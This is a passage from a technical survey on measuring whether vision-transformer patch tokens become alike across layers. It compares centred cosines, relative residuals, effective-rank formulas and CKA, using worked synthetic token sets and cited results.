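| Patch embeddings | 0.325 / 0.020 | 0.540 / 0.021 | 0.295 / 0.021 |
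| With position vectors | 0.191 / −0.002 | 0.210 / −0.005 | 0.059 / −0.005 |
| Block 5 | 0.260 / 0.001 | 0.235 / 0.004 | 0.191 / −0.004 |
| Block 6 | 0.242 / 0.084 | 0.238 / 0.014 | 0.209 / −0.004 |
| Block 8 | 0.247 / 0.048 | 0.254 / 0.011 | 0.202 / −0.004 |
| Block 11 | 0.517 / 0.012 | 0.686 / 0.005 | 0.202 / 0.005 |
| Block 15 | – | – | 0.200 / 0.057 |
| Block 20 | – | – | 0.303 / 0.105 |
| Block 23 | – | – | 0.481 / 0.111 |

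Average raw and centred similarity diverge most clearly in ViT-B. Between blocks 8 and 11, raw similarity rises from 0.254 to 0.686, while centred similarity stays between 0.005 and 0.012. In ViT-L, raw similarity ends at 0.481 and centred similarity at 0.111.

Krishna Kumar regards the high raw values as a baseline that hides the real pattern, and divides the curve of centred similarity across layers into three phases. In the "Cliff", the position vectors make the tokens less alike. In the "Plateau", which lasts 6 blocks in ViT-S, 12 in ViT-B and 14 in ViT-L, similarity stays near zero while the network extracts features. In the "Climb", the tokens become more alike again over the last three or four layers. Krishna Kumar connects this rise with neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's final features to gather around the mean of their class.

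The centred similarities support a Climb only in ViT-L. In ViT-B, centred similarity falls from 0.011 to 0.005 in the last block, and the Plateau takes up all twelve blocks, leaving none for another phase. In ViT-S, it falls from 0.084 at block 6 to 0.012 at the end. The raw average, by contrast, rises at the end of all three models.

### The centring identity

The near-zero values of the Plateau have a simpler explanation. Centred tokens sum to zero. If they also have equal lengths, their unit vectors average to zero as well, so ū = 0 in the identity for raw cosines, and the average cosine C is exactly

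C = −1 / (n − 1).

When 196 patch tokens have equal lengths after centring, C is −1/195, or −0.0051, whatever the tokens represent. All five test token sets meet this condition and get this score, including NOISE, which has no local content, and STRIPPED, whose tokens lie on a single line.

In ViT-L, the centred average after each of the first nine blocks is −0.004. Allowing for rounding, this is within about 0.001 of −1/(n − 1), the average for n centred tokens of equal length. The centred tokens therefore have nearly equal lengths, or at least lengths that have little to do with their directions. This does not show that the tokens are diverse. Neither does the disappearance of the high baseline, since subtracting the image mean would remove it from any set of tokens.

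This also affects the interpretation of the Cliff. Krishna Kumar observes that the effect of the position vectors levels off at −0.005 in both ViT-B and ViT-L, and suggests that differentiation may have reached its maximum. But −0.0051 is the arithmetic minimum for 196 tokens, and STRIPPED reaches it too. The initial value of about 0.02 probably reflects unequal vector lengths, because a patch embedding is a linear function of the pixels and high-contrast patches lie further from the mean. Adding position vectors that are similar in length to one another would make the token vectors' lengths more equal.

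The raw averages show what the position vectors contribute. In ViT-B, the shared mean accounts for about 54% of the squared length of the patch embeddings, and adding the position vectors reduces this share to 21%. This is close to the 22% expected from the lengths of the embeddings (7.9) and position vectors (9.5) if the two are at right angles and the position vectors cancel across the grid. The tokens become less alike because each one now encodes its position, while their information about the patch stays the same.

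Krishna Kumar also varied the strength of the position vectors in the trained models. Accuracy was close to chance without them and highest near their normal strength. This shows that the models depend on position information, but not that they depend on low similarity, because removing the vectors changes both.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* corrects a language-model study that used the mean hidden states of ten categories of words as its vectors. The lowest possible average cosine between ten centred vectors is −0.111. The measured average was about −0.10, but random groupings of the same words gave averages as close to the minimum or closer. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* recommends examining the spread of the cosines instead of citing their mean.

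The identity applies to the set of vectors whose mean a researcher subtracts. Subtracting a dataset mean brings the average similarity over pairs from the whole dataset close to zero by construction, but the average within each image can still vary. In *Ablating Archetypes*, for example, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered DINOv2 activations and found that subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.298 to −0.001.

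Brzozowski and Chung compare the uncentred vectors to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. That is a good argument for centring before comparing individual vectors. But they also describe the second value as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions, and it is just as consistent with centres on one line through the origin. (They subtracted the mean activation, not the mean of the centres, so the identity holds exactly only if larger clusters count for more.)

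### What a value above the minimum means

Many of the centred averages in the table are above −0.0051. By the same identity, an average is above this value whenever ū, the mean of the centred unit vectors, is not zero.

If the centred tokens all had the same length, ū would be zero, so any excess over the minimum means that their lengths differ. ū equals minus the covariance between a token's length and its direction, divided by the average length. The excess is therefore zero when length and direction are uncorrelated, even if the lengths differ, and large when the long tokens lie on one side of the mean and the short ones on the other.

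A few long tokens can make centring raise the average cosine similarity. For example, 189 tokens of length 1 might sum to zero, while seven tokens of length 10 all point in one direction, at right angles to the rest. The raw average is −0.004. The mean of all 196 tokens has length 70/196, or 0.36, and lies along the direction of the seven. Subtracting it shifts each of the other 189 tokens by 0.36 in the opposite direction. This shared shift raises the average to 0.08, although the 189 tokens have not become more alike in any useful sense.

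A simple image can have the same effect. Suppose 176 background patches share one token and 20 object patches share another. After centring, the object tokens are 8.8 times as long as the background tokens and point the other way. The average centred similarity is 0.63, even though the tokens separate object from background perfectly. This score depends on the size of the object, and drops to −0.005 if the object covers exactly half of the image.

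The final centred similarity of 0.111 in ViT-L proves that centred lengths are unequal in at least some images. A few very long tokens may be responsible, but this is an inference because the similarity tables do not include lengths. It is plausible, since other researchers have found outlier tokens in vision encoders. In ViT-S, centred similarity also rises from 0.001 to 0.084 in a single block while raw similarity falls slightly. A few tokens that suddenly grow long would explain this more easily than a gradual convergence of all the patches. Measuring the lengths, or repeating the calculation without the longest tokens, would show whether long tokens are the cause.

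### The relative residual

A simple way to avoid these problems is to keep the lengths that the centred cosine discards. Dong and colleagues define the residual of a token matrix as what remains after subtracting the closest matrix with identical rows. The relative residual is the size of the residual divided by the size of the whole matrix, so it is 0 when all tokens are identical.

If we measure size as the square root of the total squared length, the closest matrix with identical rows repeats the mean token. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) restates the residual in this form. The squared relative residual is then one minus the mean's share of the total squared length. The relative residual is 1 for BASE and 0.55, the square root of 0.30, for SHARED. If tokens have equal length, the raw similarities in ViT-B imply that it falls from about 0.86 at block 8 to 0.56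 at block 11. Differences between patches would still make up 31% of the squared length at the end of the network.

Dong and colleagues used a different measure of size in their experiments. They multiplied the largest sum of absolute entries in any one token by the largest such sum in any one coordinate, and took the square root. A single extreme token or coordinate can change their ratio a lot, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

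Dong and colleagues measured the ratio in three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 passages of 128 text tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the ratio fell rapidly towards zero in all three. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to help, but Dong and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because without residual connections the MLPs receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

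The relative residual adds no independent evidence once the raw cosine is known. *KiteNorm* (2026), which studies the training of deep transformers, finds that the various measures of rank collapse behave similarly in practice and therefore reports only an average token correlation. This is expected because, for tokens of equal length, the raw cosine determines the relative residual. The relative residual still complements the raw cosine better than the centred average does, because it measures the size of the differences between patches. Like the raw cosine, it does not show how much information a linear decoder can recover, which may be everything even when the residual is low.

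The size of the residual also affects the network's attention. Each token i is the mean m plus a residual rᵢ. Ignoring biases, the attention score of token i for token j is (m + rᵢ)W(m + rⱼ)ᵀ for some matrix W. Attention weights depend only on how the scores differ across the tokens j, so every term without rⱼ drops out, leaving mWrⱼᵀ and rᵢWrⱼᵀ. The first term is the same for every query, so it makes all patches favour the same tokens, and only the second lets different patches attend to different tokens.

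If layer normalization rescales the tokens while m makes up a growing share of their length, the second term shrinks unless the weights grow to compensate. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* cites an earlier finding that the gradient for the query weights also goes to zero as the residual does. A model can therefore have trouble using or learning from differences that an outside decoder would still recover.

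### The spread of centred cosines

After centring, the average cosine between tokens is nearly fixed, but the spread of the cosines can still vary. When the centred tokens have equal length, the mean squared cosine over all pairs, including each token paired with itself, equals one divided by the participation ratio, the effective dimension that IsoScore uses.

To prove this, let u₁, …, uₙ be the centred tokens scaled to length 1, and let M be the average of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ. The eigenvalues of M are the shares of variance along the principal directions and add up to 1. The average squared cosine is the trace of M², which is the sum of the squared shares. The participation ratio is one over that sum.

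| Set | Local content | Average centred cosine | Relative residual | Mean squared centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | kept | −0.0051 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| SHARED | kept | −0.0051 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| DOMINANT | kept | −0.0051 | 1.00 | 0.255 |
| NOISE | absent | −0.0051 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| STRIPPED | absent | −0.0051 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Together, the last two columns identify the shared mean in SHARED and the strong direction in DOMINANT and STRIPPED, but their values for NOISE are the same as for BASE. The mean squared cosine can also mislead by being high when no content is lost. DOMINANT keeps all its content but scores more than ten times as high as NOISE.

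A histogram of the cosines shows more than either average. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports a group of tokens with mutual cosines of 1. If that group contained 49 of 196 tokens, the pairs within it would make up only about 6% of all pairs. They would change an average very little but form a clear peak in a histogram.

*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler summary for language models, the share of centred variance along the strongest direction. This share is 0.02 for BASE, 0.5 for DOMINANT and 1 for STRIPPED. The paper found that it was highest in the middle layers of models that generate text, but varied much less with depth in encoders such as BERT.

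An average cosine near zero can hide large positive and negative values. In the LLaVA tokens of Wen and colleagues, 32% of all pairs have a cosine below −0.5 after image centring. The average for 576 tokens cannot fall below −0.002, so the other 68% of pairs must average at least 0.23. The strongly negative pairs alone bring the mean squared cosine to at least 0.08, which limits the participation ratio to at most 12.5 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But no single coordinate holds more than about 0.3% of the centred variance, so each high-variance direction must be spread over many coordinates.

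The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL is a more extreme case. Wen and colleagues averaged its patch features in groups of four and found a mean raw cosine of 0.993. After centring, 35.7% of pairs had a cosine below −0.9 and 38.9% had a cosine above 0.9, which limits the participation ratio to about 1.7. One coordinate holds 98.9% of the centred variance. These tokens geometrically resemble STRIPPED, but the language model answers detailed questions about images using this encoder's output. Much of the usable content therefore probably lies in the remaining 1.1% of the variance, or in differences within each group of four that the averaging removed.

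## Effective rank and dominant directions

The spread of centred cosines reveals a dominant direction only indirectly. It is more direct to measure how strongly the tokens extend along each direction and then count the directions that matter. Ordinary matrix rank counts every direction in use equally, so a trace of noise is enough to give an image's token matrix the highest possible rank. Effective rank instead weights each direction by its strength.

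### From singular values to a count

The n tokens of an image form the rows of a matrix. The first singular direction is the unit vector that maximizes the sum of the tokens' squared projections onto it, and the first singular value, σ₁, is the square root of that sum. Each later singular direction and value is defined the same way, but only over directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The squared singular values add up to the tokens' total squared length. If the tokens have zero mean, σₖ²/n is the variance along the k-th direction, so each of the fifty singular values of BASE is √196, or 14.

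Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

If fifty singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each nonzero share is 1/50, the entropy is ln 50 and the effective rank is 50. Unequal values give a lower effective rank, down to 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, and that rotating the matrix or multiplying it by a constant leaves it unchanged. They wanted it for signal-processing problems that involve adjusting parameters until a matrix loses rank, because standard numerical optimization can't work with the ordinary rank, which changes only in whole steps.

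Del Giudice (2020) describes the general idea as replacing a set of correlated variables with an equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions that all have the same variance. There are several ways to define "equivalent", and one choice is whether to square the singular values first.

Roy and Vetterli justify the effective rank, E, with an older theorem about random vectors. It considers R independent random vectors, each with M components and with variances σ₁, σ₂, and so on along its principal directions. Taking one component from each vector and multiplying them gives M^R possible products. Describing all of these exactly takes M^R terms, but for large R, about E^R terms give a close approximation. Each vector therefore contributes E significant dimensions on average. For patch tokens, however, the variances are proportional to the squares of the singular values. The theorem therefore supports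 using the entropy of the squared shares, σₖ²/Σσ², where σₖ is now a singular value of the token matrix. Roy and Vetterli's formula gives the same result when applied to the tokens' covariance matrix.

### One matrix, five counts

Three other counts use ratios instead of entropy. The first is the participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, which is the effective dimension that determines the spread of centred cosines. The second is Σσ²/σ_max², where σ_max is the largest singular value, and the third is (Σσ)²/Σσ². All five counts agree when the nonzero singular values are equal, but they can differ widely otherwise.

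| Set | Local content | Entropy of σ | (Σσ)²/Σσ² | Entropy of σ² | Participation ratio | Σσ²/σ₁² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | kept | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SHARED | kept | 40 | 22 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| SHARED, centred | kept | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| DOMINANT | kept | 45 | 33 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| NOISE | absent | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| STRIPPED | absent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

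For any matrix, the counts in this table never increase from left to right, and those further right depend more on the strongest directions. Effective ranks of 40 and 1.4 are both correct for SHARED, so a researcher could report it as either healthy or nearly collapsed.

Papers use the same names for different rank measures. Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, call (Σσ)²/Σσ² the "stable rank" and Σσ²/σ₁² the "numerical rank". Many other papers call Σσ²/σ₁² the "stable rank", and in numerical linear algebra "numerical rank" usually means the number of singular values above a small threshold. A reported rank therefore means little without its formula. For one matrix of input data, Zhang and colleagues give an effective rank of about 1,084 and a numerical rank of 13.6.

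When the tokens are not centred and their shared mean is large, the ratio Σσ²/σ₁² gives almost no information beyond the raw cosine. The first squared singular value is at least n times the squared length of the mean token, so if all tokens have equal length, the ratio is at most about 1 divided by their average cosine. At an average cosine of 0.686, the final value in Krishna Kumar's ViT-B, that limit is about 1.5, even if the differences between patches are spread evenly over every available direction.

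None of the five counts separates NOISE from BASE, and weak noise can raise them. Suppose we add noise to BASE along 145 further directions, with a variance of 0.01 along each. The noise makes up less than 3% of the total variance, but it raises the effective rank from 50 to 108 if we use the entropy of the singular values, and to 59 if we square them first. A rise in effective rank may therefore mean only that the tokens have become slightly noisier, particularly under Roy and Vetterli's original definition, which uses the unsquared values.

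### Rank and accuracy in graph networks

The main evidence that performance drops as rank falls comes from graph neural networks, which process linked items called nodes, such as scientific papers connected by citations. Each layer combines a node's vector with those of its neighbours, much as attention combines the tokens of an image. Deep graph networks often classify nodes far worse than shallow ones, and researchers usually attribute this to oversmoothing.

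Researchers had mostly measured oversmoothing with energies. The Dirichlet energy rescales each node's vector by a factor that depends on the network's averaging rule, then sums the squared differences between linked nodes. A related energy is the squared size of what remains after removing the component that dominates under repeated averaging. If the averaging weights for each node sum to one, as in attention, that component is the mean vector, and the energy is the squared size of the residual that Dong and colleagues measure.

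Zhang and colleagues object that these energies depend on the absolute size of the vectors. Suppose each layer doubles the common component and multiplies the differences between nodes by 1.2. After ten layers, the energy is 38 times its initial value, although the ratio of the differences to the common component has fallen to 0.6% of its original value. Conversely, the energy goes to zero if all vectors shrink towards zero, even if their directions stay as varied as before. Energies also require a fixed common component known in advance, whereas a rank measure can detect a collapse onto any direction.

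Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four sets of 50 nodes, each node having two features:

- All nodes have the same vector.
- All vectors lie along one direction but differ in length.
- All vectors but one lie along one direction.
- The vectors are random draws from a uniform distribution.

In the third set, a single outlier prevents both the Dirichlet energy and the average cosine distance between neighbours (one minus the cosine) from detecting oversmoothing. The other energy hardly distinguishes this set from the random one. Zhang and colleagues argue that rank measures are more reliable here because they detect approximate alignment.

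They then trained networks of eight depths, from 2 to 24 layers, on seven datasets. They used two kinds of network, one with fixed averaging weights and one with weights learned through attention. For each combination, they computed the correlation between classification accuracy and the logarithm of each measure in the last hidden layer. They first subtracted 1 from the ranks so that full collapse corresponds to zero.

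| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Effective rank (entropy of σ) | 0.91 |
| Numerical rank (Σσ²/σ₁²) | 0.84 |
| Dirichlet energy, divided by total squared length | 0.40 |
| Average cosine distance between neighbours | 0.16 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 |

The negative correlation for the ordinary Dirichlet energy means that the energy tended to be higher in the less accurate networks, whereas it should have been lower if oversmoothing caused their errors. The correlations for rank are high, but each compares networks of only eight depths, and any quantity that falls steadily with depth will correlate with an accuracy that also falls with depth. They show that rank is a better warning sign than energy in these networks, but not whether the loss of rank causes the errors.

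Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, argue that an energy can detect oversmoothing if its rescaling matches the network's averaging rule. Otherwise, a falling energy indicates shrinking vectors instead of aligned ones. This mismatch is easy to avoid in a vision transformer because attention weights always sum to one and so leave a set of identical tokens identical. The energy still depends on the vectors' absolute size, which is a reason to use the relative residual.

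### What carries over to vision transformers

The advantages of rank over energy are mathematical and apply to any token matrix. The correlation between rank and accuracy may not carry over to vision transformers, mainly because they have residual connections. Zhang and colleagues tested graph networks in which every layer also receives a transformed copy of the original input. Accuracy no longer fell with depth, and its correlation with effective rank became negative, at −0.25 and −0.54 for two choices of nonlinearity. They conclude that rank measures become less informative once a network has largely overcome oversmoothing. A transformer's residual connections work somewhat differently, but they also preserve a path for the original content.

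The theorems have a similar restriction. Zhang and colleagues prove that numerical rank converges to one in linear graph networks and in some nonlinear ones with positive vectors, all without residual connections. Dovonon and colleagues find that effective rank stays fairly high in trained twelve-layer vision transformers.

The importance of oversmoothing is also disputed for graph networks. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it matters little in practice. They compared an ordinary graph network with three designs that counteract oversmoothing, at depths from 2 to 64 layers. On the citation dataset Cora, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 77.1% with 2 layers to 31.9% with 64. One of the three designs, which feeds the initial vectors into every layer, reached 76.3% at both depths. Preventing oversmoothing kept the deep network accurate but gave no advantage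 over a shallow one. On two other datasets, the ordinary network's accuracy fell before its vectors became alike.

Kormann and colleagues suggest that deep networks often fail because each added layer brings in more distant, mostly irrelevant nodes. That explanation doesn't transfer easily to vision transformers, where attention can reach the whole image from the first block. Their finding that accuracy and oversmoothing are mostly uncorrelated is also compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results. Kormann and colleagues measured oversmoothing by cosine distance and Dirichlet energy, and cosine distance had an average correlation of only 0.16 with accuracy in the earlier experiments.

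Zhang and Papyan provide more direct evidence from vision transformers that a fall in rank is not always damaging. In their models trained without labels, converting attention heads reduced the number of directions that accounted for 99.9% of the variance in each image's centred tokens. The largest variances grew, and the smallest fell off more steeply. Yet segmentation from frozen tokens improved or stayed about the same, and maps of the three strongest directions followed object boundaries more closely. The lost variance was evidently of little use for segmentation, though it may have included fine texture that segmentation does not require.

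### Removing the coordinates with the highest variance

If a few strong directions hide local content rather than replace it, removing them should make the content easier to find. Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) on MAE, which learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches. They removed individual coordinates of the tokens, not principal directions, which can combine many coordinates.

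A linear decoder classified patches in street scenes reasonably well from MAE's tokens, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the class of the most similar labelled patch, scored only 0.058 mIoU. Removing the 10 coordinates with the highest variance raised the nearest-neighbour score to 0.170, and removing the top 200 of 768 raised it to 0.295, without lowering the linear decoder's score. Both scores began to fall when more than 200 coordinates were removed.

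Distances between the tokens of DOMINANT show why the two methods differ. The local vectors of two patches have an average squared distance of about 100. If the tokens lie on opposite sides of the dominant direction, their squared distance increases by (2a)², or 200. A token's nearest neighbour will therefore almost always lie on the same side, even if a patch with much more similar content lies on the other. A linear decoder, however, can give the dominant direction zero weight. In MAE, the 200 coordinates hold nearly all of the variance, so they largely determine every distance.

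Vanyan and colleagues also tested whether each patch in an altered image had its own original as its nearest neighbour. When they added slight noise to satellite images, this was true for only about 40–50% of MAE's patches, but for almost all of the other models' patches. After they removed the 200 coordinates, MAE did better than DINOv2 and a supervised model across the various image changes.

It is less clear what the removed coordinates contain. Vanyan and colleagues used the token of a central patch to predict how much of the whole image was road, building and vegetation. The average R² was 0.676 with all coordinates and 0.672 without the top 200, so the removed coordinates added almost no information about image context beyond what the others provided. On their own, the removed coordinates reached 0.550, compared with 0.666 for 200 coordinates chosen at random, so they do contain some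 of this information, but much of it must also be present elsewhere in the token.

Setting the same coordinates to zero made MAE's image reconstruction worse, so these coordinates may hold details of colour and texture, which are local content even if they do not help to identify roads and buildings. But the decoder was not trained on tokens with these coordinates missing, so part of the error could come from the unfamiliar input. Training a new decoder on these modified tokens would separate the two explanations.

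Vanyan and colleagues also found that rescaling every coordinate, using a normalization layer from their linear decoder, improved MAE's nearest-neighbour results almost as much as removing the highest-variance coordinates. Rescaling adds no information, so this supports the view that the useful content was compressed. In models trained without pixel reconstruction, removing the highest-variance coordinates neither helped nor harmed the nearest-neighbour results.

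### What the strongest directions encode

A newer method chooses which directions to remove based on what they encode. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, computed the principal directions of patch tokens over the whole ImageNet training set. In models trained to predict hidden patches, some of the leading directions separated the left of the image from the right and the top from the bottom. They did not find this pattern in a supervised model or in DINO, which preceded DINOv2 and learns by matching different crops of an image.

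Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues searched for such directions automatically by recording where on the patch grid each direction had a positive value, first for photographs and then for synthetic images of noise and colour gradients. If a direction is positive at the same positions in both, it cannot depend much on what the image depicts. Every model trained to predict hidden patches had at least two directions that scored above 0.75 on their measure of this agreement, while the models trained without such a task had none.

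Suppressing these directions improved nearest-neighbour segmentation on ADE20K in all six models with masked training, by 0.3 to 0.8 mIoU points. DINOv3's score, for example, rose from 43.8 to 44.6. The gains were larger in a task that uses similarities between patch tokens to separate the main object of a photograph from its background. On one dataset, the overlap with the true object rose from 63.9% to 72.6% for DINOv2 and from 66.1% to 78.1% for CAPI, another model with masked training. But Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues also used principal directions here to help choose the foreground, so suppression may not explain the whole gain.

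They avoided trained decoders in these tests because a decoder can learn to ignore the unwanted directions. The improvements therefore apply to methods that rely on distances and similarities, and do not show that the original tokens lacked content. Suppressing too many directions can also reduce accuracy. When Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues weakened every direction in proportion to its score, instead of only the highest-scoring ones, nearest-neighbour classification was slightly worse in five of six models.

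Other work gives different accounts of the strongest directions. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which uses visual features for planning in a simulated maze, reports that the first principal direction of DINOv2 and two related models captures a large amount of variance and correlates with backgrounds and distracting objects. *DINO-Tok* (2025) describes the dominant channels of DINO features as stable semantic directions, because one channel ranked among the strongest in 1,298 of 1,300 images of rulers. That consistency is evidence against a random artefact, but a component shared by all images, or one that encodes position, would be just as consistent.

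In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a few principal directions explain most of the variance within a single image, and position appears around the third to fifth direction instead of the first. This result may be compatible with that of Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues, who pooled tokens from many images. The direction that separates object from background may change from image to image, which would spread its variance over many directions in the pooled data. Left and right stay the same across images, so position can rank higher.

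### One image or many

Pooling tokens from many images can change the effective rank even more than the choice of formula. Suppose all 196 tokens of each image are identical, but the shared vector varies between images along 300 directions of equal variance. Each image's tokens are completely homogenized and have rank one, yet the tokens pooled over a large set of images have an effective rank of about 300. The pooled value reflects variation between images and is not evidence that the model distinguishes patches.

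In *On the Information Geometry of Vision Transformers*, Joseph, Agrawal and colleagues measured how quickly the variances along each token's principal directions fall off, as well as the average correlation between tokens. The first measurement suggested that the effective dimensionality of individual tokens rises across the blocks. The average correlation between tokens was lowest in the middle blocks and rose again towards the end. Individual tokens in late blocks can therefore have a high effective dimensionality while the tokens of an image become more alike.

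For homogenization, the relevant measure is the effective rank of the centred tokens of one image, averaged over images. The number of patches limits this value, since 196 centred tokens have rank at most 195 even if each token has 768 entries. It also affects values well below that limit. If tokens are random draws from a distribution with equal variance in all 768 directions, the participation ratio of 196 tokens is about 156. For 784 tokens from the same distribution, as in an image twice as wide and twice as high, it is about 388. Comparisons between models therefore need equal numbers of patches. At 224 pixels, a model with 14-pixel patches has 256 tokens and could have a higher effective rank than one with 16-pixel patches for this reason alone.

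A few long tokens can also dominate the result, because each token contributes to the singular values in proportion to its squared length. Vanyan and colleagues mention earlier reports of such tokens, mainly in uninformative background areas, and distinguish them from the high-variance coordinates of MAE. Suppose seven tokens of BASE gain a common component with a squared length of 5,000, at right angles to the local content and uncorrelated with it. After centring, the effective rank falls from 50 to 37 on singular values and to 4.1 on squared ones, although the other 189 tokens were unchanged before centring. Scaling every token to length 1 before centring brings the squared version back to about 51. If this step changes the result a lot, that suggests a few long tokens are responsible.

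## Centered kernel alignment between layers and between tokens and patches

Cosines, residuals and effective rank each describe a single token matrix without reference to the patches, so none of them can separate BASE from NOISE. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two matrices whose rows represent the same examples. Using it to compare a late layer's tokens with earlier tokens or with the patches' pixels could in principle show whether local content has survived.

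### From dot products to a score

A matrix X represents n examples, with one row for each. The dot products between all pairs of rows form an n by n table K, whose entries show how alike two examples are in that representation. A second matrix Y of the same examples gives a table L of the same size, even if Y has a different number of columns, so tokens can be compared with pixels.

The next step is to centre both tables, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean row from X and from Y before taking the dot products. CKA is then the cosine between the two centred tables, with each table treated as one long list of n² numbers:

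CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no direction in X is correlated with any direction in Y. The numerator divided by (n − 1)² is HSIC, an older test statistic for independence. Researchers can replace the dot product with another similarity function, or kernel, but nearly all published work uses this linear version.

Rotating X leaves every dot product as it was, multiplying X by a constant cancels in the ratio, and a constant shift disappears in the centring. Rescaling single coordinates does change the score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show why by writing CKA in terms of principal directions:

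CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is the i-th squared singular value of centred X, and uᵢ lists the examples' values along the i-th singular direction, scaled to length 1. The symbols μⱼ and vⱼ are the corresponding quantities for Y. CKA weights each match between directions by the product of their variances. In DOMINANT, the strong direction holds half of the variance but 98% of the sum of squares in the denominator (2,500 of 2,550).

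Kornblith and colleagues chose this weighting deliberately. They proved that any score unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same result for all full-rank matrices with at least as many columns as rows. With 196 tokens of 768 entries, such a score could not distinguish one full-rank token matrix from another. But those transformations don't affect what a linear decoder can recover, and they can change CKA, so CKA cannot measure what a decoder can recover. A decoder avoids the problem in the theorem because researchers score it on images not used to fit it.

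### What counts as an example

The rows can be the patches of one image, the tokens at one grid position across many images, or all patches pooled. The decomposition used for centring, xᵢₚ = g + aᵢ + bₚ + rᵢₚ, shows how these choices differ. Here g is the dataset mean, aᵢ is the image's part, bₚ is the position's part, and rᵢₚ is the remainder.

| Rows | Centring removes | The score compares |
|---|---|---|
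| Patches of one image | g + aᵢ | bₚ + rᵢₚ, how that image's patches differ |
| One position in many images | g + bₚ | aᵢ + rᵢₚ, how images differ at that place |
| All patches of many images | g | aᵢ + bₚ + rᵢₚ, both kinds of difference |

Only the first choice measures just the differences within an image, and even then a position code that persists between layers raises the score when the layers share no local content. With the second choice, a layer can score very high after losing every difference between patches. Suppose the image part aᵢ of an early layer varies along fifty directions with variance 1, and the local part varies along fifty other directions with variance 0.1. A later layer that keeps only aᵢ makes all the tokens of an image identical, yet its CKA with the early layer at any one position is 0.995.

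Published studies differ in what they use as rows. *VISion On Request* (2026) compares layers of a language model using the image tokens as rows. Kornblith and colleagues pooled 75,804 word tokens from 3,000 sentences to compare text transformers. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, use one CLS token per image, so their scores don't directly measure patch tokens.

The choice of what each row represents can also change CKA results in language models. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares a model's representations of English sentences with those of their Italian translations. When each row was the last token or an average of the last twenty, CKA changed across layers in roughly the same way as two neighbour-based measures. When each row was all twenty tokens concatenated, CKA was very high in the first layers, but the other two measures were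 not.

### Two wrong verdicts on the test token sets

In the test token sets, each row is one of the 196 patches. The NOISE values are averages over random draws, and the last column uses a corrected estimator explained below.

| Comparison | Local content in the second set | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE with SHARED | kept | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BASE with DOMINANT | kept | 0.14 | 0.08 |
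| BASE with NOISE | absent | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| BASE with STRIPPED | absent | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DOMINANT with STRIPPED | absent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

CKA handles SHARED correctly, since centring removes the common vector. It fails in both ways when one direction dominates. BASE and DOMINANT share fifty directions of variance 1, so the numerator is proportional to 50. The denominator is the product of √50 for BASE and √(50 + 50²) for DOMINANT, so CKA is 50/(7.07 × 50.5), or 0.14, even though DOMINANT keeps all of the local content.

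DOMINANT and STRIPPED share only the strong direction, yet their CKA is (50 × 50) / (50.5 × 50) ≈ 0.99. If DOMINANT were an early layer and STRIPPED a late one, a reader would conclude from this score that almost nothing had changed, even though the late layer had lost all of its local content.

Even a weaker extra direction, with a variance of 7.1 (about 12% of the total), lowers the CKA with BASE to 0.71. By contrast, removing one of BASE's fifty directions leaves a CKA of 0.99 with the original. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound under which small changes to a representation lower CKA only in proportion to their square, and regards this as useful robustness. The paper counts a language model's layer as affected by an instruction when its CKA falls below 0.95. By that standard, BASE could lose four directions and still count as unaffected.

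### Chance overlap and the debiased estimator

Ordinary CKA gives BASE a higher score with NOISE than with DOMINANT because of the diagonal entries of the tables, which compare each token with itself. These entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both tables even when the representations have nothing in common. They account for over 99% of the expected overlap between BASE and NOISE.

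Shuffling the rows of one matrix shows how large this effect is in general. Averaged over all shuffles, ordinary CKA equals

√(Pₓ · Pᵧ) / (n − 1),

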